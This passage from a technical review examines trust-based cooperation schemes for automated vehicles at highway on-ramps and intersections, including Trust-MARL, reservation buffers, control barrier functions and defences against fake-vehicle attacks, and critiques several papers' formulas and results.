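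SABER then uses the lowest of a vehicle's values, so reliability elsewhere cannot make up for one persistent failure. This is cautious, but a single run of bad sensor readings could keep trust in a cooperative neighbour low. SABER therefore discards the separate value for an object once the vehicle's reports about it have consistently agreed with what others see. A merging vehicle would need a similar way to restore trust in a driver who refused at first and then made room.

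## Using trust to decide whether to yield or merge

In Trust-MARL, Pan and colleagues use the trust value to guide how vehicles behave on a simulated on-ramp. The value determines which kind of game a CAV plays with a neighbour and how much weight the CAV gives to its neighbours' reward compared with its own.

### From a trust value to a manoeuvre

The trust value is an exponential average of yes/no labels and starts at 0.5. The latest label has a weight of 0.6, which Pan and colleagues call the smoothing factor. The trust threshold is 0.4.

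When trust is 0.4 or above, the CAV plays a *cooperative game*, in which it looks for the pair of actions that is best for both vehicles together. The CAV can change lanes or stay in its lane, and the vehicle that would end up behind it can accelerate, hold its speed, brake or change lanes, which makes eight combinations. The joint payoff for each combination gives efficiency and comfort a weight of 0.3 each, and optional and forced lane changes a weight of 0.2 each. This payoff has no safety term, but the reward that the CAV learns from does, with a safety distance of 4 m, or 0.13 seconds of travel at 30 m/s.

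When trust is below 0.4, the CAV plays a *non-cooperative game*. It cannot rely on an agreement and does not know the other vehicle's payoffs, so it assigns a probability to each of the four possible responses. It uses one set of probabilities for changing lanes and another for staying.

The vehicle uses the trust value only to select the game, not to calculate these probabilities. The calculation is therefore the same for a neighbour with a trust value of 0.39 as for one with a value of 0.01, although the second has a much worse record.

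The payoff formula for the non-cooperative game also looks wrong as printed. An expected payoff multiplies the payoff of each outcome by its probability, but the printed sum does this only for the other vehicle's payoffs and adds the CAV's own payoffs unweighted. Suppose merging ahead gains the CAV 4 seconds if the other vehicle brakes and loses it 28 seconds if that vehicle holds its speed. If the probability of braking is 0.95, the expected gain is 2.4 seconds. The unweighted sum is −24 seconds at any probability, so the merge would look bad even if the other vehicle were certain to brake. This may be a misprint, but software written from the formula would have the same error.

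It is also unclear which game a CAV plays with a human driver it trusts. Under the threshold rule, it would play the cooperative game. But Pan and colleagues say elsewhere that a cooperative game forms only after another CAV replies to an invitation, and an HV usually cannot reply.

The trust value *T* also determines a *cooperation factor*:

*c* = (*T* − 0.4)/0.6.

The factor is 0 at the threshold and 1 at full trust. The higher it is, the more weight the CAV gives its neighbours' reward relative to its own. In TGLD, Pan and colleagues use a similar weighting but compute the trust value differently.

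### A switch that copies the neighbour's last move

With the published smoothing factor of 0.6, the trust value depends mostly on the neighbour's latest action. The update is *T*′ = 0.4*T* + 0.6 after a cooperative step and *T*′ = 0.4*T* after a refusal, so the value is at least 0.6 after any cooperative step and at most 0.4 after any refusal. The next table shows one neighbour's trust value over five steps.

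| Step | Neighbour's action | Trust value | Game | Cooperation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None yet | 0.50 | Cooperative | 0.17 |
| 1 | Cooperates | 0.80 | Cooperative | 0.67 |
| 2 | Cooperates | 0.92 | Cooperative | 0.87 |
| 3 | Refuses | 0.37 | Non-cooperative | None |
| 4 | Cooperates | 0.75 | Cooperative | 0.58 |
| 5 | Refuses | 0.30 | Non-cooperative | None |

The game column copies the neighbour's last action at every step. The neighbour's earlier actions affect only the size of the cooperation factor, and only while the game is cooperative. Even then the effect is small, because the factor jumps to at least 0.33 after any cooperative step.

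The settings are exactly at the boundary of this behaviour, because the threshold of 0.4 equals 1 − 0.6. After about 40 cooperative steps in a row, the stored value can round to exactly 1 at standard computer precision. One refusal then lowers it to exactly 0.4, which still counts as trusted, so the CAV would ignore the refusal. Smaller smoothing factors give more weight to earlier behaviour, as the next table shows for the same threshold.

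| Smoothing factor | Refusals needed to fall below 0.4 from just under 1 | Cooperative steps needed to reach 0.4 from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Tit for tat is a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It does well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player wants to reward cooperation and punish defection. At a merge, the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move, so copying the partner tends to lead to one of the two bad outcomes, in which both vehicles wait or both push on.

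If two CAVs simply copy each other and both start by yielding, both keep yielding and neither goes. If one starts by yielding and the other by pushing on, they swap roles at every step. The cooperative game can break these patterns when the two CAVs have exchanged messages, because it picks one pair of actions for both, such as one changing lanes while the other brakes. It does not help with an HV that cannot reply.

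### Flicker and slow human reactions

If the CAVs update trust as often as they exchange data, ten times a second, a CAV can switch games every 0.1 seconds. If a partner's label alternates between 1 and 0, the trust value eventually alternates between 0.71 and 0.29, and the cooperation factor appears at 0.52 and disappears again five times a second.

Sensor noise could cause this even when the partner is clearly yielding. Suppose the partner brakes steadily at 1.7 m/s² and the CAV counts 1 m/s² or more as cooperation. If the CAV estimates braking from readings 0.1 seconds apart, with the typical error of 1.4 m/s², about 31% of the labels will be wrong. The game would then change at least four times a second. SUMO, the traffic simulator that Pan and colleagues used, supplies exact positions and speeds by default, so this problem would not appear in its simulations.

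Separate thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 would not stop the CAV from switching back and forth between games, because the alternating trust value still crosses both at every step. The designer would have to lower the smoothing factor or update trust less often. Pan and colleagues define one of their measures in simulation steps but report it in seconds, which would be consistent with a one-second step. In that case, the CAV could change games at most once a second, but a ramp vehicle at 20 m/s would travel 20 m between updates.

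Human reaction time causes a different difficulty, because the CAV can record a willing driver's delay as refusal. Suppose the main-lane driver in the running example intends to yield but takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. At ten updates a second, the CAV records 15 refusals, and the first lowers the trust value from 0.5 to 0.2. When the driver brakes, a single cooperative label, based on one tenth of a second, raises it to 0.6. A driver who touches the brake because of the car ahead would produce the same jump.

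A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how much lane the ramp vehicle has left. Under the break-even rule, the vehicle needs a higher probability that its partner will yield as its remaining lane gets shorter, but Trust-MARL's threshold is 0.4 whether the vehicle has 100 m left or 40 m.

Pan and colleagues define trust for each pair of vehicles but give no rule for combining several values into one cooperation factor. A merging CAV often has at least two relevant neighbours, the car ahead of the gap and the car behind it. Suppose their trust values are 0.92 and 0.2. Averaging them gives a trust value of 0.56 and a cooperation factor of 0.27. Using the lower value puts the CAV in the non-cooperative game with both neighbours. Using a separate factor for each neighbour gives 0.87 for the first and none for the second. These choices would produce quite different driving, and anyone reproducing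 the system would have to guess which to use.

### The simulated ramp

The simulated road is a 10 km highway with two main lanes and a single-lane ramp. The highway's speed limit is 33.3 m/s, and the ramp's advisory speed is 22.2 m/s. CAVs exchange data with others within 100 m.

Pan and colleagues varied the traffic (300, 600 or 900 vehicles an hour) and the share of CAVs (0%, 30%, 70% or 100%). One vehicle in five came down the ramp. They ran each combination with ten random seeds, which varied the drivers' traits. Each run had an hour for the traffic to settle, then five measured hours. At 900 vehicles an hour, that makes about 9,000 merges for each combination, far more than in most tests of merging planners, so differences of a few percentage points are unlikely to be chance.

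The CAVs learned with multi-agent soft actor-critic (MASAC), which encourages exploration by also rewarding varied choices. Training started with 300 vehicles an hour, all of them CAVs. Human drivers and denser traffic were added in stages, and the last stage randomly varied the traffic level and the share of CAVs. Trust-MARL earned more reward in training than MASAC alone and three other learning algorithms. But trust changes how much the neighbours' reward counts, so the totals may not be directly comparable.

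Traffic was light even in Pan and colleagues' "high-density" case. At 900 vehicles an hour, each main lane carries about 360 an hour upstream of the ramp, or one every ten seconds, whereas a highway lane can carry roughly 2,000 an hour. If cars arrive at random, almost half of the gaps are longer than the 7.5 seconds that a ramp vehicle starting from a standstill needs in the running example, so many merges should involve no conflict.

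The reported travel times are too long for such light traffic. At the drivers' desired speed of 30 m/s, 10 km takes 333 seconds. At 900 vehicles an hour, the average times were 700 to 780 seconds, or 14.3 to 12.8 m/s, so vehicles were probably queuing, most likely at the merge.

The MOBIL settings for the simulated human drivers let them change lanes even if the new follower has to brake at up to 4 m/s², which is the threshold for harsh braking. A lane change can therefore make a neighbour brake that hard without being a deliberate defection.

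### Results

Pan and colleagues compared Trust-MARL with three other methods: fixed merging rules, MARL without explicit cooperation, and a method that uses trust and fixed payoffs but does not learn, which they credit to Ahmad and colleagues. The table gives the results at 900 vehicles an hour when every vehicle is a CAV, except for the recovery time, which comes from a separate test.

| Method | Collision rate | Mean travel time | Jerk | Recovery time |
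|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5.2% | 780 s | 1.5 m/s³ | more than 1000 s |
| MARL without cooperation | 4% | in between | in between | 820 s |
| Trust without learning | about 3.2% | in between | in between | 610 s |
| Trust-MARL | 2.5% | 700 s | 0.8 m/s³ | 410 s |

Trust-MARL did best on every measure. Compared with fixed rules, it roughly halved collisions and jerk and shortened travel time by 10%.

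These headline figures, however, come from traffic with no human drivers. Every vehicle runs the same software and can exchange messages, which removes the uncertainty that a trust value is meant to handle. Pan and colleagues report less detail for traffic that includes human drivers, where Trust-MARL's collision rate fell below 3% once more than 70% of vehicles were CAVs.

The "collisions" may also include near misses. Pan and colleagues use "collision" and "conflict" interchangeably, and they report that 10.5% of merges ended in conflict under fixed rules when all drivers were human, which is far higher than the crash rate for real merges. The comparison between methods can still be valid if collisions were counted the same way for each, but the percentages are not crash risks.

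For the recovery test, the researchers suddenly cut the share of CAVs, for example from 70% to 30%, and measured how long the main lanes took to return to 90% of their earlier throughput. The trust value alone cannot explain the 410-second recovery, because five updates remove 99% of the influence of its past values. The recovery time more likely reflects how quickly queues cleared, and all three components of Trust-MARL may have contributed.

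In a further test, traffic rose to a peak of 1,000 vehicles an hour on the highway and 250 on the ramp. For the first 90 minutes, Trust-MARL got 10 to 15% more vehicles through the merge than the next best method, and it delayed the drop in capacity there by about 15 minutes. But flow on the main lanes then collapsed towards zero about 15 minutes earlier than under the other methods, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the CAVs using up the available gaps sooner.

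### The ablation and the claim about harsh braking

Pan and colleagues ran an *ablation*, removing parts of the system to find out what each contributes, because the comparison above does not separate the effect of trust from those of learning and game theory. Their table gives percentage "reductions" relative to fixed rules in dense traffic.

| Configuration | Collision rate reduction | Travel time reduction | Jerk reduction |
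|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory only | 2.1 | 6.8 | 13.2 |
| MARL only | 1.7 | 5.4 | 11.0 |
| MARL and game theory | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| MARL, game theory and trust | 1.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 |

Larger reductions are better, so under these headings the full system performs worst of the four and game theory alone performs best. Adding trust lowers the improvement in jerk from 9.8% to 7.4%. Pan and colleagues, however, credit the full system with the strongest gains.

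They reach their conclusion partly by reading the table's columns in different ways. They treat the first figure as a collision rate, writing that Trust-MARL cuts collisions "to 1.2 %", but treat the 3.8 and 7.4 in the same row as reductions. No single reading makes the table agree with the rest of the results. If 1.2% is a rate, it is less than half the 2.5% they report for dense traffic with only CAVs, their best case. If all the figures are levels where lower is better, a jerk of 7.4 m/s³ would be about nine times the 0.8 m/s³ in the main comparison. If 3.8% and 7.4% are reductions, they are much smaller than the 10% and 47% in the main comparison, though the CAV shares may have differed.

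The ablation is the only support for the claim that CAVs without trust are "prone to over-commit to cooperation and brake harshly when partners defect". The claim is plausible, because a CAV has less room to brake as the ramp runs out and could have to brake harder. But Pan and colleagues do not report how often a CAV braked at 4 m/s² or more, or how many of those stops followed a refusal, so the claim is their explanation of the results and not something they measured.

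Average jerk does not show how often vehicles brake hard. One hard stop with a jerk of 10 m/s³ for half a second adds only 0.007 m/s³ to the average over a 700-second trip. Even a correct table showing lower average jerk with trust would mostly reflect thousands of small speed changes. A direct test would script some partners to refuse to cooperate, run the same encounters with and without the trust value, and compare the hardest braking in each.

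A corrected version had probably not appeared by late 2025, since *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (November 2025) still cites the June 2025 preprint.

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026), a later paper on merging, estimates how much each CAV's action adds to the risk of a collision instead of using a trust value. It does this by generating possible responses of the surrounding traffic. Training then requires each CAV to reduce risk by an amount that fits what it can do. In dense simulated traffic, CARGO's success rate was 66% higher than the best competitor's, and its crash rate was 56% lower than the lowest among its competitors. Because the 66% gain is relative, the best competitor succeeded in at most about 60% of cases, so the merge was much harder than the one on Trust-MARL's ramp.

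### Adding a language model

*Trust-Based Multi-Agent Framework for On-Ramp Merging Integrating Large Language Models* (2025), the direct follow-up to Trust-MARL, puts a large language model (LLM) above the trust-based learning. In its three layers, trust-based reinforcement learning handles each vehicle's encounters, a fine-tuned LLM coordinates the vehicles in an area, and a reward function steers traffic as a whole. A fourth component retrieves stored examples to adjust decisions to new conditions. The abstract reports significant improvements in safety, efficiency, comfort and adaptability, but gives no figures.

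These layers closely follow CCMA, an earlier system that does not use trust. *A Cascading Cooperative Multi-agent Framework for On-ramp Merging Control* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of CCMA in simulation. Its language model, GLM-4v-9B, receives images of the road along with each vehicle's position and speed. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 50,000 samples from a trained reinforcement learning program. In one example, vehicle 904 is trying to merge, and the model outputs an instruction for vehicle 392 to move left and make room.

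Zhang and colleagues also measured what each layer adds. The table gives the share of merges that succeeded.

| Layers in use | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 72% | 65% | 57% |
| With the language model | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| With adjusted rewards as well | 89% | 81% | 72% |

In heavy traffic, the language model added 6 points and the adjusted rewards another 9. The full system had no collisions at any traffic level, whereas the strongest competing algorithm collided in 19% of cases in heavy traffic. But 28% of the full system's merges in heavy traffic still failed. Since none of these failures was a collision, the vehicles presumably waited too long to get into the main lane in time.

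CCMA's results cannot be used to predict what a trust value would add, because its lowest layer does not use one. A useful test would run the lowest layer with and without trust while keeping the upper two layers fixed.

An LLM may also decide too slowly to keep up with a moving partner. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose *CoLMDriver* system has vehicles negotiate in language, name unstable computing delays as one obstacle to using LLMs directly in cooperative driving. If the ramp vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, a half-second change in the delay moves the point where it receives its answer by 10 m.

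*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) found a "trust-agreement gap" in repeated negotiations between LLM agents. The agents identified a hidden saboteur within a few games, but accurate trust scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement. Explicit instructions on how to use the scores raised it by up to 23 percentage points.

### Adapting to a driver without a trust value

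*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that responds to uncooperative drivers by adjusting its estimate of what each human driver wants and planning around it. The method does not assess whether drivers can be trusted. It is one of the few cooperative methods that researchers have run on real vehicles.

The method uses a *potential game*, in which each vehicle has its own score and a single system score for all vehicles rises whenever one vehicle improves its own score by changing its action. When the system score is at its highest, no vehicle can do better by changing its action alone. In the merge table, either vehicle going first while the other yields is stable in this sense, and the planner chooses the order with the higher system score.

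A vehicle's score combines progress, comfort and the difference between its own and another vehicle's arrival times at the point where their paths cross. In the running example, the ramp vehicle reaches the merge point in 5.0 seconds and its partner in 4.5 seconds, a difference of 0.5 seconds. If the ramp vehicle slows to 16 m/s, it arrives after 6.25 seconds and the difference grows to 1.75 seconds. The difference would also grow if the ramp vehicle sped up enough to arrive more than 0.5 seconds before its partner. The arrival-time term favours a larger difference whichever vehicle goes first, and progress and comfort help decide the order.

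The planner updates two sets of weights while the vehicles are moving:

- The *influence weight* measures how much each vehicle affects the system. It uses the Shapley value, a game-theoretic measure of what a player adds on average to the groups it could join. A vehicle in the middle of a conflict has a high weight, and one that has left the area has a weight of zero.
- The *preference weights* estimate how much a human driver values personal progress and comfort compared with avoiding conflicts. After each step, the planner compares the action it predicted for the driver with what the driver did, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

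If a driver keeps accelerating when expected to slow down, the potential-game planner raises its estimate of how much that driver values progress, then gives the driver priority and slows the CAVs. Trust-MARL responds to the same behavior by leaving the cooperative game. Yielding to a driver who keeps pushing ahead is usually right at a merge, so the potential game suits merging better than copying the driver's last move.

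Fang and colleagues tested the method at a simulated intersection without traffic lights, with about eight vehicles per trial. They simulated human drivers using a model that was fitted to recordings from an intersection in Shanghai and grouped drivers as aggressive, normal or conservative. A trial succeeded if all vehicles cleared the intersection within 40 seconds without colliding. The researchers ran 100 trials for each share of CAVs.

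| Updated during the encounter | 37.5% CAVs | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set of weights | 79% | 87% | 88% | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| Preference weights only | 89% | 90% | 86% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| Influence weights only | 90% | 91% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| Both | 93% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Comparing the last two rows suggests that learning a driver's preferences probably helps by a few points. Over all six shares, the full method succeeded in 578 of 600 trials, compared with 555 without the preference updates, a gap that chance would seldom produce. The difference averages 4.2 points at the five shares that include human drivers. When every vehicle is a CAV, there are no drivers to learn about, so the 2-point difference there gives a rough idea of the noise in 100 trials.

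The same experiment provides better evidence against assuming cooperation than Trust-MARL's ablation does. One competing planner, based on a conventional cooperative game, assumes that every participant will cooperate. With human drivers present, it collided in 9 to 18% of trials, compared with 0 to 1% for the adaptive method. When all vehicles were CAVs, none of the seven methods collided. The two planners differ in other ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of assuming cooperation, but it is consistent with the idea that the assumption is dangerous.

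### The field test

The field tests took place at a Tongji University test site. Each scene combined two or three real CAVs with several simulated human-driven vehicles placed in the same digital map, for a total of five to twelve vehicles. The planner issued new control actions ten times a second, and safety drivers could take over at any time.

As a baseline, the researchers tested two CAVs running a driving start-up's software alongside a real human driver. In this run, all three vehicles accelerated towards the intersection for the first 8 seconds. At about 10 seconds, they were so close together that they braked abruptly and deadlocked. The human driver then went first, but the two CAVs stayed where they were until their safety drivers intervened at roughly 24 and 35 seconds.

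For the adaptive method, the researchers added three simulated human-driven vehicles. The initial plan let one of the real CAVs and two simulated vehicles go early. The third simulated vehicle did not follow this plan and kept accelerating, so the planner reclassified it as aggressive and slowed the CAV until that vehicle had passed. The system also suggested speeds to the real human driver, who was free to ignore them. After 2 seconds, the driver thought about accelerating, but a second later saw several vehicles approaching fast and followed the suggestion.

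The test shows that the method can run in real time on real cars, but not that it handles real uncooperative drivers. The vehicle that did not follow the plan was simulated, and the real driver received advice that the driver in the baseline run did not. The two runs also had different numbers of vehicles, and the start-up's software may not be typical of other driving systems. The method assumes that every vehicle within 80 m, including those with human drivers, reports its position and speed without error. An ordinary car on a ramp sends no reports, so a CAV would have to measure the car's motion with its own sensors and estimate the driver's preferences from noisy data.

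## Using trust to set gaps and safety limits

In Trust-MARL, the trust value determines whether a CAV cooperates with a neighbour. A vehicle can also use the value to decide how much room to leave, regardless of which vehicle goes first. A car with low trust in the vehicle ahead can follow at a greater distance and still cooperate, so if its estimate is too low, it leaves a larger gap than necessary but can still merge.

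In *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026), an automated truck follows a human-driven truck and widens its gap as its trust in the driver falls. The driver's trust in the automated truck also changes during the drive. At full trust the gap is at its minimum, for example a 1-second headway, which is 25 m at 25 m/s. If the gap grows in proportion to the loss of trust, reaching an extra 25 m at zero trust, a trust value of 0.6 gives a gap of 35 m.

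### Reserved space at an intersection

Autonomous intersection management (AIM) replaces traffic lights with a computer that takes reservations. An approaching vehicle sends its speed, predicted arrival time and intended lanes. The computer simulates the vehicle's path, surrounds it with a *buffer* of extra space and time, and grants the request unless the buffer overlaps another vehicle's. A refused vehicle has to ask again. The original system gives every vehicle a buffer of size 1, which prevents collisions as long as they all follow their approved paths closely.

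Some vehicles will not cooperate. AIM-Trust, built by Cheng and colleagues, aims to give trusted vehicles small buffers and untrusted ones large buffers. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning chooses each buffer from the vehicle's trust value, starting point and destination, so no fixed rule links trust to buffer size.

The trust value is based on counts of evidence. Roadside units check whether a vehicle keeps to a smooth path and obeys the speed limit on its way to the intersection, and the computer checks its behaviour again after it crosses. A crossing is positive evidence only if the vehicle followed its approved path and had no collision, so a careful vehicle also loses trust when another one hits it.

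The network gets a smaller reward for a clean crossing when the buffer is large, because large buffers hold up traffic. In the experiments, the penalty for a collision is nine times the reward for a clean crossing with the same buffer. Suppose a clean crossing earns 1.4 points with a small buffer and 1.0 with one large enough to rule out collisions. If the small buffer leads to a collision with probability *p*, its average reward is 1.4(1 − 10*p*), which is more than 1.0 when *p* is below about 2.9%. A network trained this way will therefore use buffers that allow some collisions if they speed up traffic enough.

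Cheng and colleagues compared AIM-Trust with the original fixed buffer (AIM-1) and with a network that learned to set buffers without trust values as input (AIM-RL). They trained both learning systems ten times. Each test consisted of ten vehicles crossing ten intersections.

| Untrusted vehicles | Fewer collisions than AIM-1 | Fewer collisions than AIM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 51% |
| 40% | 83% | 50% |
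| 60% | 79% | 64% |
| 80% | 84% | 18% |
| 100% | 89% | 72% |

The smallest improvement over AIM-RL is 19.18% in the paper's text but 18.18% in its table. One figure is probably a misprint, and the difference is too small to matter.

The last column is harder to explain, because the advantage falls to 18% when four in five vehicles are untrusted, then rises to its highest value when all of them are. With no trusted vehicles to distinguish, AIM-RL could have learned to give every vehicle a large buffer. Trust values may still have helped by showing which untrusted vehicles misbehaved most, but variation between training runs probably explains part of the change. The improvement over the fixed buffer is much steadier. Most of it could come from learning to set buffers rather than using a fixed one, since AIM-RL also had far fewer collisions than AIM-1.

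Cheng and colleagues then removed traffic flow from the reward and set the collision penalty at 40 points. The network learned to choose large buffers, and no vehicles collided at any share of untrusted vehicles. They do not report how many fewer vehicles got through.

### A limit on how fast the gap may close

A buffer reserves room in advance. On an open road, a car has to keep adjusting its distance, and a *control barrier function* (CBF) does this by limiting its acceleration at each instant so that a safety condition keeps holding. The condition that Ahmad and colleagues use to prevent rear-end collisions is

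*h* = gap − *φv* − Δ ≥ 0,

where *v* is the following car's speed, *φ* is a reaction time and Δ is a minimum distance. They set *φ* to 1.8 seconds and Δ to 3.78 m, which the examples below round to 4 m. The margin *h* is the room left over. At 30 m/s, the car needs a gap of 58 m, so a gap of 78 m leaves a margin of 20 m.

A rule that only required *h* to stay positive would let the car drive at full speed until the margin had gone, when it might be too late to brake. The CBF therefore also limits how fast the margin may shrink. In one second it may lose at most a fraction *k* of its present size, so the car can use up a large margin quickly but must approach a small one slowly. The margin changes at a rate equal to the speed of the car ahead, minus *v*, minus *φ* times the following car's acceleration *a*. The limit on acceleration is therefore

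*a* ≤ (speed of the car ahead − *v* + *kh*)/*φ*.

Suppose the following car is doing 30 m/s, the car ahead is doing 20 m/s, the margin is 20 m and *k* is 0.5 per second. The acceleration limit is (20 − 30 + 0.5 × 20)/1.8, which is 0. The following car may hold its speed but not accelerate, and it must brake as soon as the margin shrinks.

In the barrier from *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons* (2025), the minimum gap depends on the closing speed as well as the follower's own speed.

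### What a trust value changes

Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, multiply the rate *k* by the trust value of the car ahead. A low value limits how fast the margin can shrink, so the car behind must begin braking sooner but can brake more gently. The next table shows the effect at the running example's speeds, with *k* equal to 0.5 times the trust value and the car ahead staying at 20 m/s.

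| Trust in the car ahead | *k* per second | Gap when braking begins | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 78 m | 1.9 m/s² |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 91 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 158 m | 0.7 m/s² |

All three cars end up with the same gap, 40 m at 20 m/s. Trust changes only how they reach that gap, whereas in AIM-Trust and the truck example it changes the size of the gap.

Distrust leads to gentler braking only if it comes early. If the car trusts the one ahead fully until the gap is 78 m, and the trust value then drops to 0.2, the limit falls from 0 to (−10 + 0.1 × 20)/1.8, or −4.4 m/s². The car then brakes harshly although the car ahead has not changed its speed. A planner that uses trust this way must restrict how fast the trust value can fall, or at least how fast *k* can follow it.

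A trust value of 0 causes a similar problem. When *k* is 0, the margin is not allowed to shrink at all, so a car closing at 10 m/s would have to brake at 5.6 m/s² even if the other car were 300 m away. This matters because every vehicle in Ahmad and colleagues' system starts with a trust value of 0. They give multiplying by the trust value only as an example, and a designer could avoid the problem by setting a minimum for *k*.

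One of the 2024 paper's worked equations also has a minus sign before the margin term, where the general formula has a plus. With the minus sign, a car would have to brake harder the further away it was, so the minus sign must be a misprint.

Ahmad and colleagues simulated 30 CAVs approaching an intersection at a rate of 400 an hour. They compared trust-scaled limits with a fixed *k* of 0.1 under three weightings of travel time against energy use. Average travel times were 22.2 to 25 seconds with trust-scaled limits and 27.6 to 30.1 seconds with the fixed *k*, a reduction of 17 to 20%. Fuel consumption fell by 4 to 6%.

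The comparison does not show whether the time savings came from trust estimates or from a less cautious setting. A fixed *k* of 0.1 treats every car as the table treats a car with a trust value of 0.2. The researchers did not test a fixed *k* of 0.3, which might have saved as much time without a trust estimate.

### Keeping clear of vehicles that may not exist

In both of Ahmad and colleagues' papers, a roadside coordinator keeps a queue of the CAVs approaching an intersection without traffic lights, normally in order of arrival. It tells each CAV to keep clear of the vehicle ahead in its lane and the vehicle due to cross each conflict point just before it. An attacker can exploit this by registering nonexistent vehicles, known as a *Sybil attack*.

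Suppose car C is driving behind car A, and the attacker inserts a fake car B between them. The coordinator tells C to keep clear of B. If B's reported position then moves forward past A, C follows it and runs into A.

C can defend against this by keeping a safe distance from every vehicle ahead of it in the queue, up to and including the first with a trust value of at least 0.9. If B's trust value is below 0.9, C also keeps a safe distance from A. This does not require a larger gap if B is real and well behaved, because keeping a safe distance from B already puts C far enough from A.

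A new CAV starts with a trust value of 0, so the vehicles behind it treat it as possibly fake until it has passed enough checks. How long that takes depends on the fade factor, which the papers do not give. A CAV earns at most 2.4 points per update. If the constant for missing evidence is 2, as in Cheng and colleagues' formula, a fade factor of 0.9 lets a CAV reach a trust value of 0.9 after 14 updates. With a fade factor of 0.8, its trust value cannot exceed 0.86, so the coordinator would never fully trust any CAV.

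The 2024 version also allows for sensor noise and for small falsifications that pass the system's error checks. Each car subtracts an allowance from its measured margin, which is 1.9 m if positions may be wrong by 0.5 m and speeds by 0.5 m/s. In a simulated attack that combined fake vehicles with falsified data, the 2023 version violated the rear-end condition and two cars collided, while the 2024 version kept them apart.

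### Slow and fake vehicles in the queue

When vehicles cross in order of arrival, one slow vehicle can also delay every vehicle whose path crosses its own. Ahmad and colleagues call a CAV uncooperative if it is abnormally slow, whatever the cause, and no other slow vehicle is holding it up. The coordinator counts the slow vehicles in each lane, including those stuck behind an uncooperative one, and moves the lanes with the most to the back of the queue. If one lane has three and another has two, their priorities are 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 and 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, so the lane with three goes last.

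With two to eight uncooperative CAVs spread over three lanes, average travel times were between 270 and about 300 seconds when the coordinator kept the order of arrival. With rescheduling, the longest average was 74 seconds. This is the largest effect in either paper, but it does not depend on a trust value, since the coordinator needs only the vehicles' speeds.

The coordinator starts sorting the queue by trust when a set share of the vehicles have trust values of 0.1 or lower that are not rising. In simulations with 2 to 15% fake CAVs, this reduced the real CAVs' travel time and fuel consumption. It also reduced their energy use, as measured by acceleration, but that gain disappeared as the share of fake CAVs grew.

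Any new order has to be final early enough for a car to stop. At 30 m/s, that is at least 80 m before the conflict point if the car brakes harshly, at the simulated maximum of 5.886 m/s². Stopping at a comfortable 2 m/s² would take about 229 m, most of the 300 m approach in the simulation.

The greatest danger in removing a suspected fake vehicle is that it may be real. In the 2024 scheme, the coordinator monitors any vehicle whose trust stays below 0.9 without rising, and after a set period moves it back in the queue. A car behind the suspect still keeps its distance until its own sensors should be able to detect the suspect, and ignores it only if they detect nothing there. Ahmad and colleagues prove that this is safe for a real vehicle flagged by mistake, provided the other cars can see it.

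Their simulations relax that condition. When the cars' vision was right 85 to 95% of the time, 95 to 99.96% of the runs with a wrongly flagged vehicle ended without a collision. They report 100 runs per setting, which cannot produce a figure of 99.96%, because a single collision would lower the result to 99%. The 95% collision-free rate is worrying, since it means that one in 20 runs with a wrongly flagged vehicle ended in a collision, though the researchers consider such false flags very unlikely with their own trust formula.

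### What the safety guarantee assumes

Both papers include proofs that the CAVs will not collide. The proofs depend on the following assumptions:

- Attackers do not hit other vehicles and do not try to make others hit them.
- The coordinator is honest, and the number of fake vehicles is limited.
- Measurement errors stay within a known bound.
- Each car satisfies its safety conditions when the limits first apply to it.
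- Updates come every few milliseconds, and the penalty for breaking a rule is large enough to bring a trusted vehicle below 0.9 at once.

The first assumption is reasonable for an attacker who wants to cause a traffic jam or make two other cars crash, but it leaves out the ordinary driver who fails to notice a merging vehicle. The proofs therefore do not cover the most common kind of defection at a ramp.

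The initial condition also excludes many merges. In the running example, the ramp vehicle would merge 30 m in front of a partner travelling at 30 m/s, but the 1.8-second rule requires a gap of 58 m. The partner would start with a margin of −28 m, so the guarantee would not apply.

Finally, a car may be unable to brake hard enough when the vehicle ahead is much slower. If its margin is exactly 0, it has to brake at a rate equal to its closing speed divided by 1.8 seconds. Its maximum braking rate is 5.886 m/s², so it can do this only at closing speeds up to 10.6 m/s.

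Another approach gives each vehicle a limit that depends only on its own actions. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), two neighbours compute the same safety margin from the positions and speeds they broadcast, and each may use up a fixed share of it. If both keep to their shares, the pair stays safe without sharing their planned accelerations. The fixed shares also rule out some safe combinations, such as one vehicle using most of the margin while the other brakes.

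Any split is safe as long as the two shares add up to 1, so a trust value could set it. The two vehicles would have to agree on the split, however, because shares based on two private trust values might add up to more than 1. An HV has not agreed to any share.

### Robots that go their own way

Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022), in *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, consider robots whose neighbours may not follow any common rules. An *uncooperative* robot pursues its own task and ignores the others, while an *adversarial* one tries to collide. Each robot has to work out from motion alone which kind it is facing.

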